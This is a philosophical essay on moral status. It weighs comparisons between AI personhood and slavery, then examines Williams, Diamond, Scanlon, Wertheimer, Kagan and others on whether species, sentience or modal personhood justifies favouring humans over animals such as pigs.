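Schwitzgebel and Garza say that giving an AI with a human-like mind a lower status because it is legally property would be about as odious as doing the same to a human slave. In an early 1990s article, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum felt that refusing constitutional rights to an AI was akin to slave owners refusing them to slaves for not being white. He finally rejected the comparison, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood adapted from the 2026 book *The Problem of Personhood*. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom the essay also quotes, called the denial of legal personhood to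 autonomous AI agents, at best, "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us".

Legal personhood is a poor test of prejudice because companies and ships can have it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Hundreds of experts signed a letter against the idea. Whether they were right depends largely on how best to assign liability, and refusing this status to a robot with no feelings or desires would not wrong it.

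*Tool or Colleague?* raises the more basic objection that the way we talk leads us to see persons where there are none. The promoters of Ai-Da, a humanoid robot from 2019, call it "she" and exhibit its "self-portraits". The philosopher Johanna Seibt says that social robotics has "a description problem", because even verbs such as "ask" and "observe" imply human capacities. We also explain a chess computer's moves by saying that it wants to win. Daniel Dennett defended this as a useful way to predict what a machine will do, and Chopra and White build on it to treat programs as agents with intentions. But the prediction can succeed even if the machine wants nothing, and Jennifer Hornsby adds that such machines are artefacts people made for their own purposes.

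This is a powerful objection to comparing today's chatbots with slaves. Slave owners lived among people who talked, mourned and ran away, and had no serious reason to doubt that those people had minds. The comparison relies on that certainty, even though whether chatbots have minds is the point in dispute. By likening their ancestors to appliances, it may also offend the descendants of slaves, as PETA's exhibition did.

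The objection doesn't refute Schwitzgebel and Garza, because they compare slaves only with machines that have minds like ours. The fact that somebody made such a machine would not excuse treating it worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years and painlessly kill him on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The parents say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Nobody accepts this defence, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the makers of a conscious, human-like machine would have duties to it beyond those they owe to strangers.

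The essay also quotes Mary Midgley's remark that "It is not possible to treat something as both a tool and a colleague". Slave owners came close to doing this when they relied on the skill and judgement of people they could sell, and it was wrong because those people were never tools. Midgley's remark gives us a reason to settle what a machine is before we decide how to treat it, but we can't settle that by asking how useful it is or who paid for it.

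In a 2010 chapter with the deliberately provocative title "Robots should be slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued, as Schwitzgebel and Garza report, that we should make only robots simple enough for us to own without wronging them. Under this policy, nobody would make artificial persons, so nobody would have to decide how much their interests count.

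## Being human as a reason that needs no further reason

Bernard Williams thought the bystander needs no reason beyond "she is human". He argues in *The Human Prejudice* that critics who ask for one misunderstand what people are claiming when they favour humans, and that whatever criterion the critics would use instead of being human has no better support. He does not claim that humans have some quality that makes them count for more than pigs.

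### More important to us

Williams says that nearly everyone who wrote about human nature in the Renaissance believed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch's followers thought this importance was high because man was so splendid. Luther thought man was wretched and fallen, but he also thought the fall was a central concern to God. In the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are in a pitiless universe. Williams groups Russell with the others because he too rated human importance on a cosmic scale, though he rated it very low. Williams prefers the attitude of Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.

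Williams thinks there is no such scale. If nobody is watching from outside, human lives can be important or unimportant only from our own point of view. So the bystander need only think that "human beings are more important to us", not that the woman is more important to the universe than the pig. Williams finds this preference unsurprising, since "we" are human beings.

This answers the charge that the bystander claims too much, but another critic will say that "important to us" isn't yet a reason. Williams asks in reply why self-awareness and rationality, which Singer cites to explain why killing a human is usually worse, should count as reasons when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, we value being human too, so it should also count. If they count because it is simply better that the world should contain them, we are appealing to the cosmic scale again, and our best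 qualities are "being cheered on by the universe". Williams grants that Singer wouldn't say this, because Singer is a utilitarian who thinks suffering is ultimately what matters.

But the university course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that critics don't need a cosmic scale either. Someone who says that a pig's pain matters as much as a woman's is also speaking from a human point of view. Giving up the cosmic scale removes a bad argument from both sides but doesn't settle their disagreement.

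In a passage that Grau quotes, Savulescu says that pain is bad and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever we happen to care about. Williams denied that such reasons exist. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from his existing motives, which include his loyalties and projects as well as his desires. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau replies that deliberation can change what people care about, and that if such reasons do exist, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. If so, we can't use a theory of reasons to decide whether species counts. The bystander's critic doesn't need Savulescu's theory anyway, because nearly everyone already cares about pain, including a pig's, though they disagree about how much to care.

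### An observer who feels everything

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows of every creature's suffering and cares about all of it equally. The rest of us care most about suffering close to us, and they say we should correct this bias by asking what the observer would want. Williams thinks that being this observer for even a few seconds would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really acted on the observer's outlook would annihilate the planet if he could. He sees our inability to care equally about all suffering as a condition of our sanity, not a prejudice.

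Singer and Savulescu both reply that Williams's observer notices only suffering. Singer says he has always counted pleasures and satisfactions too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who also saw these to want the planet destroyed. Grau thinks Williams simplified on purpose. He recalls how, in *The Brothers Karamazov*, Alyosha refuses to make a whole world happy by torturing one child to death. Someone who truly felt the world's suffering might likewise find little consolation in its pleasures.

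Critics of speciesism aren't asking anyone to feel all this suffering, though the argument may be right about what a person who did would feel. A nurse deciding whom to treat first after a train crash can give every passenger's injuries the same weight without sharing anyone's pain, and she would do her job badly if she shared it. The nightmare also gives us no reason to favour humans over pigs. An observer who took on only human suffering would find that unbearable too, and we don't conclude that a foreigner's toothache matters less than a neighbour's.

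### Aliens who would manage without us

Williams then imagines that intelligent aliens have landed. If they came to kill us or to help us, he thinks, we would know what to do. In a harder case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking, and have long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species makes societies unstable, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters organise under the banner "Defend humanity".

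That slogan appeals to loyalty to one's species. We understand it at once, and Williams infers that we already had the idea. He thinks people rely on the same idea when they give human beings special consideration because they are human. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature we live with can appeal to its own species in return.

Williams then makes the aliens' plan more drastic. Knowing our history, they might conclude that nobody can reform our prejudices and that this part of the universe won't improve until we are gone. He doesn't say they would conclude this, or that people who believe in universal moral principles would have to agree. But if such people hesitated, he doesn't see how they could be sure they weren't giving in to one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

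In a reply to Williams that Grau quotes, Singer writes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could see no alternative to removing us. But if there were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the instinct to side with his species, just as he would reject siding with his race. Savulescu suggests instead that self-interest could justify resisting even if morality required us to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether someone with universal principles could defend resistance on moral grounds.

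Some people with universal principles could oppose the aliens without appealing to species. A woman who thinks it wrong to kill the innocent to improve the world could make the same complaint if the aliens were planning to remove a population of peaceful Martians. Most of us would side with those Martians, although we don't belong to their species. Regan, as a defender of rights, would have had no obvious reason to collaborate either. So the drastic plan is a problem for utilitarians more than for critics of speciesism in general. The milder plan is harder to oppose in this way, since nobody dies. But the resisters would then be defending largely a way of life, and people can be loyal to a way of life without thinking about species.

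Grau suspects that no argument will bring the two sides together. He cites McMahan, who was inclined to conclude that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species, if we could end predation without much sacrifice on our part. Williams thought there was something crazy about trying to police nature, and he counted such a conclusion against the argument for it. Still, many people would leave predators alone and also doubt that a pig's pain counts for less than an equal human pain, so they don't fully belong to either side.

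### Whether a racist could ask the same question

A segregationist might put Williams's question to a white neighbour who wants the town's schools to admit black children. He might say that federal officials are coming with fine principles and no feeling for how the town lives, and ask which side the neighbour is on. Williams can't reply that loyalty to a group makes no sense as an ethical idea, because he compares the resisters with people who defend an ethnic or cultural identity, such as Basque separatists. He adds that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties.

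He also cannot rely on his point that animals, unlike the victims of racism, will never speak for themselves, because the aliens speak for themselves very well. He could reply instead that nobody was trying to remove the segregationist, that the officials wanted white families to share their schools, and that losing a privilege is different from losing your life or your language.

But this reply counts against the bystander, because the pig wasn't trying to remove anybody either. Williams notices that critically minded people tend to approve of loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones. He calls the reason for this a good question but doesn't answer it. One likely answer is that a weak group's loyalty mostly protects its members, while a strong group's loyalty harms outsiders. Humans are the weak group when the aliens land, but they are the strong group on a farm. A country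 may put its own people first when it is resisting an invasion, but it doesn't follow that it may dump poisonous waste on a harmless neighbour in peacetime.

Williams would probably have accepted much of this. He says that opponents of the human prejudice quite often have a point about particular policies, and that concern for animals is itself part of being humane. His aliens show that loyalty to our species is an idea we have and can make sense of, but not how much we may harm others for its sake. Grau, who finds the case against factory farming utterly convincing, argues that being human can matter morally but doesn't try to decide when or how much. He even allows that an animal might, in certain circumstances, have a moral status equal to a human's or higher, so his view doesn't exclude anyone in advance.

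### What we learn at the table

Savulescu objects that species is arbitrary because it depends only on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. Grau answers that people who say "she's human" have in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and partly moral. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the population is silicon-based, and expects that this wouldn't bother us much. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because we would still regard the silicon-based people as human.

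Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, describes how we come to have our everyday idea of a human being. We don't eat our dead, even when lightning killed them and the meat might be first class. We hold a funeral for a child two days old but not for a puppy. We give children names, and when Dickens's Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty", this is wrong in a different way from cheating her of an inheritance. We learn what a human being is partly through these practices, which don't rest on a list of human capacities or interests, and also by "sitting at a table where WE eat THEM".

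Diamond is a vegetarian herself, but she complains that Singer's kind of vegetarian objects only to the killing and the suffering, and so should be happy to eat a lamb that a car has just hit. Hardly anyone would be happy to eat a pedestrian who had been hit. If we ask only why we don't kill people for food, we miss the thought that "a person is not something to eat". Savulescu argues that we don't value human beings as such, because we disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage. Grau uses Diamond's example against him, since we still don't eat those patients after they die.

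Diamond considers the objection that, if our practices teach us what a human being is, a slave society might seem to teach its members that slaves are another kind of thing. She doubts that slavery works quite like that. A hard-headed slave owner who hears that his neighbour freed all his slaves on his deathbed may think the neighbour foolish, but he would think him batty if he had freed his cows. The owner can see that his slaves are human, and he withholds part of the treatment that would normally go with seeing it. Diamond also quotes George Orwell, who went to Spain to shoot Fascists but couldn't fire at one who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man had become "visibly a fellow-creature".

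Diamond thinks animals can be fellow creatures too. We feed birds in winter and think that a hunted animal deserves a sporting chance. We teach children not to pull the cat's tail, but we also serve them ham. She would criticise our treatment of pigs by bringing out our discomfort with these conflicting practices, not by arguing that pigs and people are equals. She accepts that this won't work on someone who has no such responses to animals, but she thinks an abstract principle of equality would move them even less.

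McMahan thinks we should treat individuals according to their own characteristics, but in a remark quoted by Grau he admits that he would find it difficult to justify treating human and animal remains differently. He asks whether this counts against his view or whether his view counts against the practice. For the bystander's case, it may do neither. A woman could bury her dead, name her children and shudder at cannibalism, and still think that a living pig's pain counts for as much as an equal human pain. Diamond wouldn't put it like that, because she denies that a creature's capacity to suffer is enough to show what we owe it. But nothing she says excludes the pig from our concern, and she writes of a "dark side of human solidarity", which she likens to the dark side of solidarity within a sex or any other human group.

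### Human birth

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Thomas Scanlon gives being human a narrower role. He thinks treating others rightly means acting in ways we could justify to them. A newborn baby can't assess a justification, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will, so it isn't obvious why we owe them one. Scanlon answers that a person's human birth gives us a strong reason to give them the same status as other humans, because they are born to us or to others to whom we owe justification. He denies that it is a prejudice to act on this reason.

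An adult Martian would qualify through her own ability to weigh reasons. Her baby would presumably qualify through her, if we apply Scanlon's reasoning to Martians. The pig doesn't qualify in either way, although Scanlon accepts that an animal's pain gives us a reason to prevent it. So he does limit who is owed justification, but he doesn't limit it to our species.

A critic may ask why a child's being born to one person should create obligations for everyone else. If strangers must treat a baby well only out of respect for his mother, they owe the justification to her, and an orphan seems to lose his protection when she dies. Scanlon needs every human child to have a claim on all of us from the start. Williams and Diamond would say that we already think of children this way, and that we don't infer it from who their parents are.

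Setiya's humanism protects the baby too. It holds only that *some* of our reasons for caring about humans are limited to our own species. Other reasons may also apply to pigs, and an obvious candidate is the fact that something hurts.

### Enough, but not required

Wertheimer is the most exact about what the appeal to humanity leaves open. He holds in *Slandering Speciesism* that being human is sufficient for moral equality but not necessary. Similarly, a season ticket is sufficient to get you into a football ground but not necessary, because you can also buy a ticket for the day. A steward who turned away everyone without a season ticket would wrongly exclude people with day tickets. Someone who argues as follows makes the same mistake.

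1. Every human being is our moral equal.
2. This pig is not a human being.
3. Therefore, this pig is not our moral equal.

The conclusion would follow only if no nonhuman could be our equal, and Wertheimer denies that people have generally believed this. Critics make the same mistake in reverse. According to Wertheimer, the philosopher David Boonin sets out to attack the claim that every human being has a right to life, but objects that other beings might have that right too. This doesn't refute the claim, which is only about human beings.

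Of the three rules for weighing pain, Wertheimer's principle conflicts only with rule C, which gives an infant's pain a fifth of the weight of an adult's. It is compatible with rules A and B because both give every human's pain full weight, though they differ on how to weigh the pig's.

The principle also does not fully settle who is human. Williams thinks a fertilised egg belongs to our species but is not yet a human being. He recalls that the philosopher Jonathan Glover enraged an opponent of abortion by saying the man would have a complaint if someone promised him a chicken dinner and served him an omelette of fertilised eggs.

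Wertheimer thinks beings who aren't human could qualify as our equals in a second way. If aliens arrived who could make agreements with us and keep them, they would have claims on us because they would make those claims. If they cared about their infants and their disabled as we care about ours, he would recognise those infants and disabled aliens as equals too. He doubts that we must give civil rights to any other primates until some of them learn to say "I promise" and mean it. Neither way of qualifying strictly excludes anybody, so to leave the pig out, Wertheimer has to add that there is no third way. His support for this is his opinion that nobody has yet given a good enough reason to make people sacrifice much for animals. His critics think that "it can suffer" is that reason. Even if he is right, the pig isn't worthless, since "between being treated like us and treated like dirt lie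 great plots of possibilities".

Wertheimer also describes the form of racism that would match his principle, which is the belief that belonging to your own race is sufficient, but not necessary, for being your equal. This belief is harmless, because it follows from believing that all humans are equal. He is right about the logic, but it suggests that he and Singer are mostly addressing different questions. Singer objects to giving animals' interests less weight, and Wertheimer's principle doesn't give anybody's interests less weight.

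### A tie or a rank

When the bystander says that the woman matters more, he might mean that she ranks higher, or only that he is tied to her as a fellow human. If he means only the tie, his reason is of the kind that McMahan limits to people in a particular relationship, so a visiting Martian needn't share it. Wertheimer suggests in *Understanding Speciesism* that people could regard animals much as brothers regard the rest of humanity, favouring each other without denying that outsiders are their equals.

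On this reading the bystander could agree that the two pains matter equally and still spare the woman. But a tie justifies less than a difference in rank would. Ties often permit us to help our own people first, but except in defence they seldom permit us to harm others for our people's benefit. You may pull your brother out of a river before you help a stranger, but you may not take the stranger's kidney to save your brother's life, let alone lock the stranger in a shed because your brother would enjoy the result. A tie among humans might therefore excuse the bystander, who helped one of two and hurt neither, without excusing a farmer who keeps pigs in misery to sell cheap bacon.

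Williams seems to have a tie in mind when he says that humans are more important *to us*. But if being human matters only to humans, we can fight hostile aliens but can't complain that they have overlooked something about us. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger was in the right to attack him and that he was in the right to strike it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Most people would say that an alien who tortured a child had wronged her, and that he ought to be able to see it. To convince him, they would have to mention something he could care about without being human, such as her pain or the life she had hoped to lead. Some of these reasons might also apply to the pig.

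## Sentience, personhood and possible personhood as boundaries

If a child's pain could be a reason to act, even for an alien, the capacity for pain seems a better boundary than species. But rejecting species as the boundary doesn't establish that the capacity for pain should replace it. As Wertheimer points out in *Understanding Speciesism*, the case for protecting animals needs its own arguments. The usual candidates to replace species are mental: the ability to feel, the ability to reason, or at least having had the chance to become someone who reasons.

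### Where interests begin

The case for sentience starts from what it takes to have an interest.

1. We can give weight to a being's interests only if it has some.
2. A being has interests only if things can go better or worse for it.
3. Things can go better or worse for a being only if it is sentient.
4. So only sentient beings have interests for us to weigh.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and few people doubt the converse of the third, that pain is bad for whoever feels it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch says in Preposterous Universe's *Jonathan Birch on Animal Sentience* that if a system can have experiences that feel good or bad, its interests matter morally.

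Kagan rejects the third step, which excludes oak trees. He thinks that a plant is obviously harmed if it gets no water. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) answers that a plant, like a car or a painting, may be damaged without being harmed. He also responds to the objection that plants, unlike cars, have interests because they have natural purposes. He doubts that there are natural purposes, and adds that if purposes were enough, a car would have an interest in being oiled.

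Whether he is right depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, the third step follows. If getting what you want, knowledge or friendship also matters, the answer depends on whether something without consciousness could want things, know things or be a friend. For each of these goods, Lee lists philosophers who have argued that it requires consciousness. Others disagree, including those who think that an unfeeling machine could have aims of its own. According to Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Kagan now thinks that moral standing requires either sentience or agency, and he understands agency as having preferences, however minimal, about how one's life goes.

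*Ethics without sentience* summarises a more radical doubt, raised by the philosopher Kammerer. He thinks that if the mind is wholly physical, conscious experience either doesn't exist or is very different from how it seems to us from the inside, and that in neither case can it have the moral importance we give it. Most people will find it easier to doubt one of his premises than to doubt that toothache matters, but his argument shows that even "because it hurts" is a disputed reason for moral concern.

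### An accusation that fits every boundary

Kagan complained that Singer's line rests on intuition as much as the speciesist's does. He calls Singer a "sentientist", meaning someone who counts only the interests of feeling beings. We could easily coin a similar word for anyone who draws a line, and Lee points out that the standard argument against speciesism has a form we can reuse for any group of beings.

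1. Equal interests matter equally.
2. According to X-ism, the interests of Xs matter more than the equal interests of others.
3. Therefore, X-ism is false.

An accusation of prejudice is an argument against racism when it is aimed at people who favour white people, and against speciesism when it is aimed at people who favour humans. A gardener who believes that oaks have an interest in rain can make the same accusation against Singer, who counts only sentient beings. A neighbour who believes that rivers have an interest in flowing freely can then make it against the gardener, who counts only living things. The accusation has the same form each time, so we can't use its form to determine which accuser is right.

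Lee thinks the accusation fails against Singer because its second premise assumes that the beings outside the boundary have interests. The speciesist accepts that a pig has interests but discounts its pain, whereas Singer does not accept that an oak has interests.

Even if only conscious beings have interests, it doesn't follow that consciousness is what matters morally. Lee notes that only non-fundamental things have interests, since quarks and other fundamental particles have none, yet nobody thinks that being non-fundamental matters morally. He therefore defines sentientism as the view that consciousness is *what makes* a being capable of faring well or badly.

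This is a good reply on Singer's behalf, but it isn't enough to establish his conclusion, because Lee takes for granted the first premise, that equal interests matter equally. The bystander could agree that the pig has interests because it is conscious and still think they matter less than the woman's. *What is sentience?* treats whether sentient beings count at all as only the first stage of an inquiry into why sentience matters. Someone can answer yes and then say that reason, or some other capacity, determines how much each being counts.

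### Humans without the chosen capacity

Suppose the farmer says that full weight belongs only to beings who can reason. The usual reply is the argument from species overlap, which philosophers called the argument from marginal cases until Harlan Miller suggested in 2002 that they rename it.

1. Suppose a being's interests have full weight only if it has a certain mental capacity, which no other animal has.
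2. For any mental capacity that no other animal has, some humans lack it too.
3. So, on this supposition, some humans' interests do not have full weight.
4. But every human's interests have full weight.
5. So the supposition is false.

If the farmer tried a less demanding capacity, such as recognising a familiar face, to include more humans, he would also include many animals. Jaquet lists such overlaps: babies aren't rational and psychopaths lack a moral sense, while pigs are self-aware, elephants have excellent long-term memories, and beavers and crows use tools. To justify favouring all humans over all other animals, a feature would have to matter morally and belong to all humans and no other animals. Having human parents fails this test because it doesn't matter morally, and sentience fails because other animals have it too.

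This argument does not rely on a charge of prejudice. It would work just as well against a farmer who loved pigs and had chosen his test fairly, because he already believes its fourth step. For the same reason, it does not work against anyone who gives up that belief. The sincere theorist who thinks that only beings with plans matter for their own sake knows that her view excludes newborn babies and accepts this, so we need an argument about babies to show that she is wrong.

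Dorf on Law's *Sentience and Honorary Membership in the Club of the Morally Entitled* (2016) holds that we owe an infant no less protection from torture than we owe a rational adult, because torture is wrong due to the victim's capacity to suffer, not any capacity linked to intelligence. This is very persuasive about torture. The article extends the claim to slaughter, where it is easier to dispute, since an adult who dies loses plans that no infant has made.

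### What is normal for the kind

Like Finnis, Carl Cohen appeals to the baby's kind rather than her abilities. In Jaquet's summary, Cohen held that all humans, and only humans, have a rational essence. On this view, even a woman who will never reason has that essence, so the argument from species overlap doesn't refute it. Jaquet objects that we couldn't even begin to check who has such an essence. We can observe whether a crow uses tools, but we have no way to look for a hidden rational nature in a pig.

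The appeal to kinds protects an infant because of the group she belongs to. Dorf on Law rejects the idea that a baby's right not to be tortured depends on her being an honorary member of an intelligent group. Cohen could reply that her membership is not honorary, because she is as fully human as her mother. But his explanation of why hurting her is wrong would still depend on what other people can usually do.

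Every being also belongs to many kinds. The woman is a human, a primate and a mammal, and most mammals don't reason. Cohen can answer that species explains more about how an animal develops than the wider groups do. But suppose one pig in a billion was born able to reason and talk as well as we can. Judged by what is normal for pigs, he would count for no more than any other pig. Hardly anyone would accept this while he was pleading for his life, so we would have to treat him as an equal because of his own abilities. Cohen would then need to explain why we should judge the baby, but not the pig, by what is normal for its kind, and so why belonging to a kind can raise a being's standing but never lower it.

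### People who might have been persons

Kagan's modal personism protects many of the same humans without relying on what other members of their species are like. It gives more weight to the interests of modal persons, beings who are or could have been persons, than to the equal interests of ordinary animals.

Imagine a girl who is born healthy but suffers severe brain damage in a car crash a week later, and grows up with a mind about as developed as a pig's. She never becomes a person, but unlike any pig, she could have become one if the car had braked in time. On Kagan's view, her pain counts for more than a pig's equal pain because of what was possible for her as an individual, which is an advantage over Cohen's view.

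In 2016 Kagan didn't claim to fully explain why it should matter what someone could have been, but he pointed out that we reasonably regret a lost good more when it was nearly ours. DeGrazia replies with an example from American football. A team loses because its kicker misses the last kick of the game. The fans may well feel worse if the ball hit a post than if it went far wide, but the team gets no points in either case. Likewise, we can regret that the girl never became a person without giving her the status of one. Her misfortune might be a reason to do something extra for her, as we might for anyone injured by a careless driver, but that doesn't mean her toothache matters more.

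In *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, Roberts (2018) doubts that Kagan can ever offer more than the bare intuition that possible personhood matters. If Kagan can't, his view has the same weakness he found in Singer's.

### Two infants and a clever dog

DeGrazia also compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres. One has the condition because something went wrong in the womb. The other's condition is genetic, and we are to assume that he couldn't have existed with different genes. Modal personism ranks the first infant higher because he could have been a person and the second could not, although neither will ever be conscious. The result seems just as strange for adults who can feel pain. If two patients had the same limited minds and the same toothache, modal personism would require a nurse to find out whether an accident or a gene caused each patient's mental limitations,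 and to treat the accident victim first.

Kagan anticipated this. McMahan reports in *On 'Modal Personism'* that Kagan doubted a small change in someone's genes would have produced a different individual, so patients like the second might be very rare. If there are any, Kagan's intuition is that they rank no higher than an animal with a similar mind. Few people who think that every human counts equally will be satisfied with that.

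McMahan thinks there are far fewer modal persons than Kagan supposes. On McMahan's account of what we are, each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, so nothing that never had this capacity could have been one of us. He says most severely impaired people lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious. If so, there was never anyone there who could have become a person. The girl in the car crash would still count as a modal person, because she was conscious for a week, but most of the people Kagan wanted to protect would not. McMahan admits his account is controversial, and he grants Kagan's more familiar assumptions for the rest of his argument.

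McMahan also objects that Kagan's definition of modal persons leaves out potential persons, such as healthy newborns, who can still become persons. If it matters that the girl could have been a person, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter at least as much that a newborn can still become one. Kagan mentioned that we could include potential persons. But then a foetus shortly before birth might count for more than a severely impaired adult with a similar mind, because it may be closer to personhood, and Kagan suggests that closeness could affect how much a modal person counts. McMahan infers that a late abortion might then be worse than killing the adult, which he expects most people to find hard to believe.

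A boundary drawn at possible personhood could also include dogs. McMahan imagines that scientists insert genes into a dog's brain so that new tissue grows and the dog becomes noticeably cleverer every month, until after several years it is a person. DeGrazia, who uses a similar case, answers the objection that somebody else would have replaced the dog by pointing out that you were once a newborn without reason or self-consciousness, and nobody replaced you. Once the technique existed, every ordinary dog would be able to become a person. McMahan thinks the difference between a baby's potential, which comes from within, and the dog's, which comes from outside, is one of degree, because babies also need a great deal of help.

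The table shows whose interests would get full weight under each proposal, assuming that pigs are not persons and that the two adults have minds like a pig's.

| Boundary | Newborn baby | Adult injured in infancy | Adult impaired by genes | Pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personhood | No | No | No | No |
| What is normal for the kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Modal personhood, without potential persons | Left open | Yes | No, if he couldn't have existed with other genes | No |
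| Modal personhood, with potential persons | Yes | Yes | No, if he couldn't have existed with other genes and nobody can now alter his mind | No, unless we learn to turn pigs into persons |

McMahan calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of being human, but still suspects that speciesism is "a mere prejudice". The objections to modal personism don't support the charge of prejudice, since they show at most that the view is false or poorly motivated.

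### The right beings for the wrong reason

Jaquet argues in his 2024 paper that even if modal personism survives these objections, it would not justify what the bystander did, although the woman is a modal person and the pig isn't. His principle is that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature. This depends on distinguishing the reason people give for their conduct from the feature that causes it. He cites a 2011 study of eight Israeli judges, who approved about 65 per cent of parole applications just after a food break and a shrinking share as the next break approached. Hunger or tiredness probably affected their decisions, but no judge would have offered it as a reason.

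Jaquet then imagines a planet where all the bald aliens are miserable and all the hairy ones are happy. Rick, who is bald, thinks the miserable should come first, so he helps the bald. He isn't a racist, since he helps them because they are miserable. Another alien helps the same individuals because they are bald like him. Even if misery is a good reason to help someone, it can't justify what this second alien does, because it isn't why he does it. In the same way, if people favour humans because they are human, the fact that humans are also modal persons can't justify that preference.

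Unlike the argument from species overlap, this argument doesn't need examples such as a baby who can't reason or a crow that uses tools. It applies to every attempt to defend favouring humans by pointing to something other than species, including Cohen's rational essence. But it concerns people's motives, and we may also want to know which choice was right. Suppose a doctor gives the only bed to the sicker of two patients because she likes his accent. Her reason was bad, but he should have had the bed, and the other patient has no claim to it. If modal persons do count for more, the bystander may similarly have spared the right one for a bad reason.

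Jaquet accepts that his argument does not work against someone who switches from favouring humans as such to favouring modal persons, even though the switch would leave pigs no better off. He replies that the main evidence for modal personism is our feeling that humans matter more, and that this feeling comes from noticing that they are human, not from thinking about what they could have been. Like his warning about tainted intuitions, this reply counts against her only if species doesn't matter.

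### From a boundary to a scale

All these proposals give full weight to whoever is inside a boundary. Kagan's later view, from 2019, instead makes moral status a matter of degree, rising with a being's mental capacities. Capacities that the being will or could develop, or could have had by now, can raise its status further, but only if it already has some status because of what it can actually feel or want. Ouyang contrasts this hierarchical view with unitarianism, the view that every being that counts at all has the same status. Singer is a unitarian in this sense.

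This condition answers one of DeGrazia's objections. He described a mouse that loses the use of its cerebrum in the womb, before it can feel anything, and is later born alive. If possible personhood raises a being's status, possible sentience should presumably give this mouse some status too. DeGrazia finds that strange because nothing can ever hurt the mouse, but on the later view it has no status.

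Suppose that on a scale of moral status the woman has a status of 1, a newborn baby 0.6 and a pig 0.3, and that each faces five units of pain. If we multiply pain by status, their pains count for 5, 3 and 1.5. These figures are invented, but they place the baby between the woman and the pig, which a rule with only two weights can't do. A low place on the scale needn't mean bad treatment. As DeGrazia notes, Kagan thinks that most of the harm we do to animals is unjustified.

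Ouyang thinks Kagan's best argument for a scale of moral status is about how we should distribute resources. Many people believe that we should reduce inequality or give priority to the worst off. If mice have the same status as we do and much worse lives, these principles seem to require us to spend most of what we have on mice. Kagan finds this absurd, and he thinks it doesn't follow if animals have a lower status. Some critics reply that animals' lives go better than he supposes, or that we would seldom know how to improve them.

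Ouyang thinks our sense of absurdity is itself biased. An ancient Chinese emperor would have found it outrageous to be asked to give most of his wealth to his subjects. Powerful people tend to confuse what suits them with what is right, and humans have more power over animals than any emperor had over peasants, who, unlike mice, could revolt. This is a fair reason to trust the intuition less, but Ouyang admits it doesn't show that we ought to give most of our resources to animals. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities*, also argues that our intuitions support Kagan's ranking less than they first seem to.

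A scale of moral status creates a problem that a single boundary avoids. Ordinary adults differ in memory and reasoning, so if status depends on such capacities, a forgetful woman should count for slightly less than her sharper sister. Kagan considers replying that these differences in status are too small to matter in practice, but he recognises that most people would deny that they exist.

He therefore suggests that moral rules have to suit the abilities of those who follow them. Because we can't reliably recognise thousands of levels of status, he thinks there are only a few, and that all ordinary adults are on the same one. He means this literally, not as a convenient fiction. But a scale with a few levels has boundaries between them, and someone just below a boundary can ask why so small a difference in ability should make so large a difference in status. There is also still a boundary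 at the bottom, between beings with some status and beings with none.

Ouyang objects that creatures with better minds would need different steps in moral status. An alien who can distinguish 100,000 levels might give Luka a status of 1 and his slightly cleverer friend Peter 1.1, while humans give them both 1. Suppose a doctor can save only one of them, and that the life ahead of Luka is worth 1.05 to him, while Peter's is worth 1 to Peter. Weighted by the human statuses, Luka's life counts for 1.05 and Peter's for 1, so she should save Luka. Weighted by the alien's statuses, Luka's life counts for 1.05 and Peter's for 1.1, so she should save Peter. Kagan's account treats both rankings as correct, so it doesn't tell her which one to follow.
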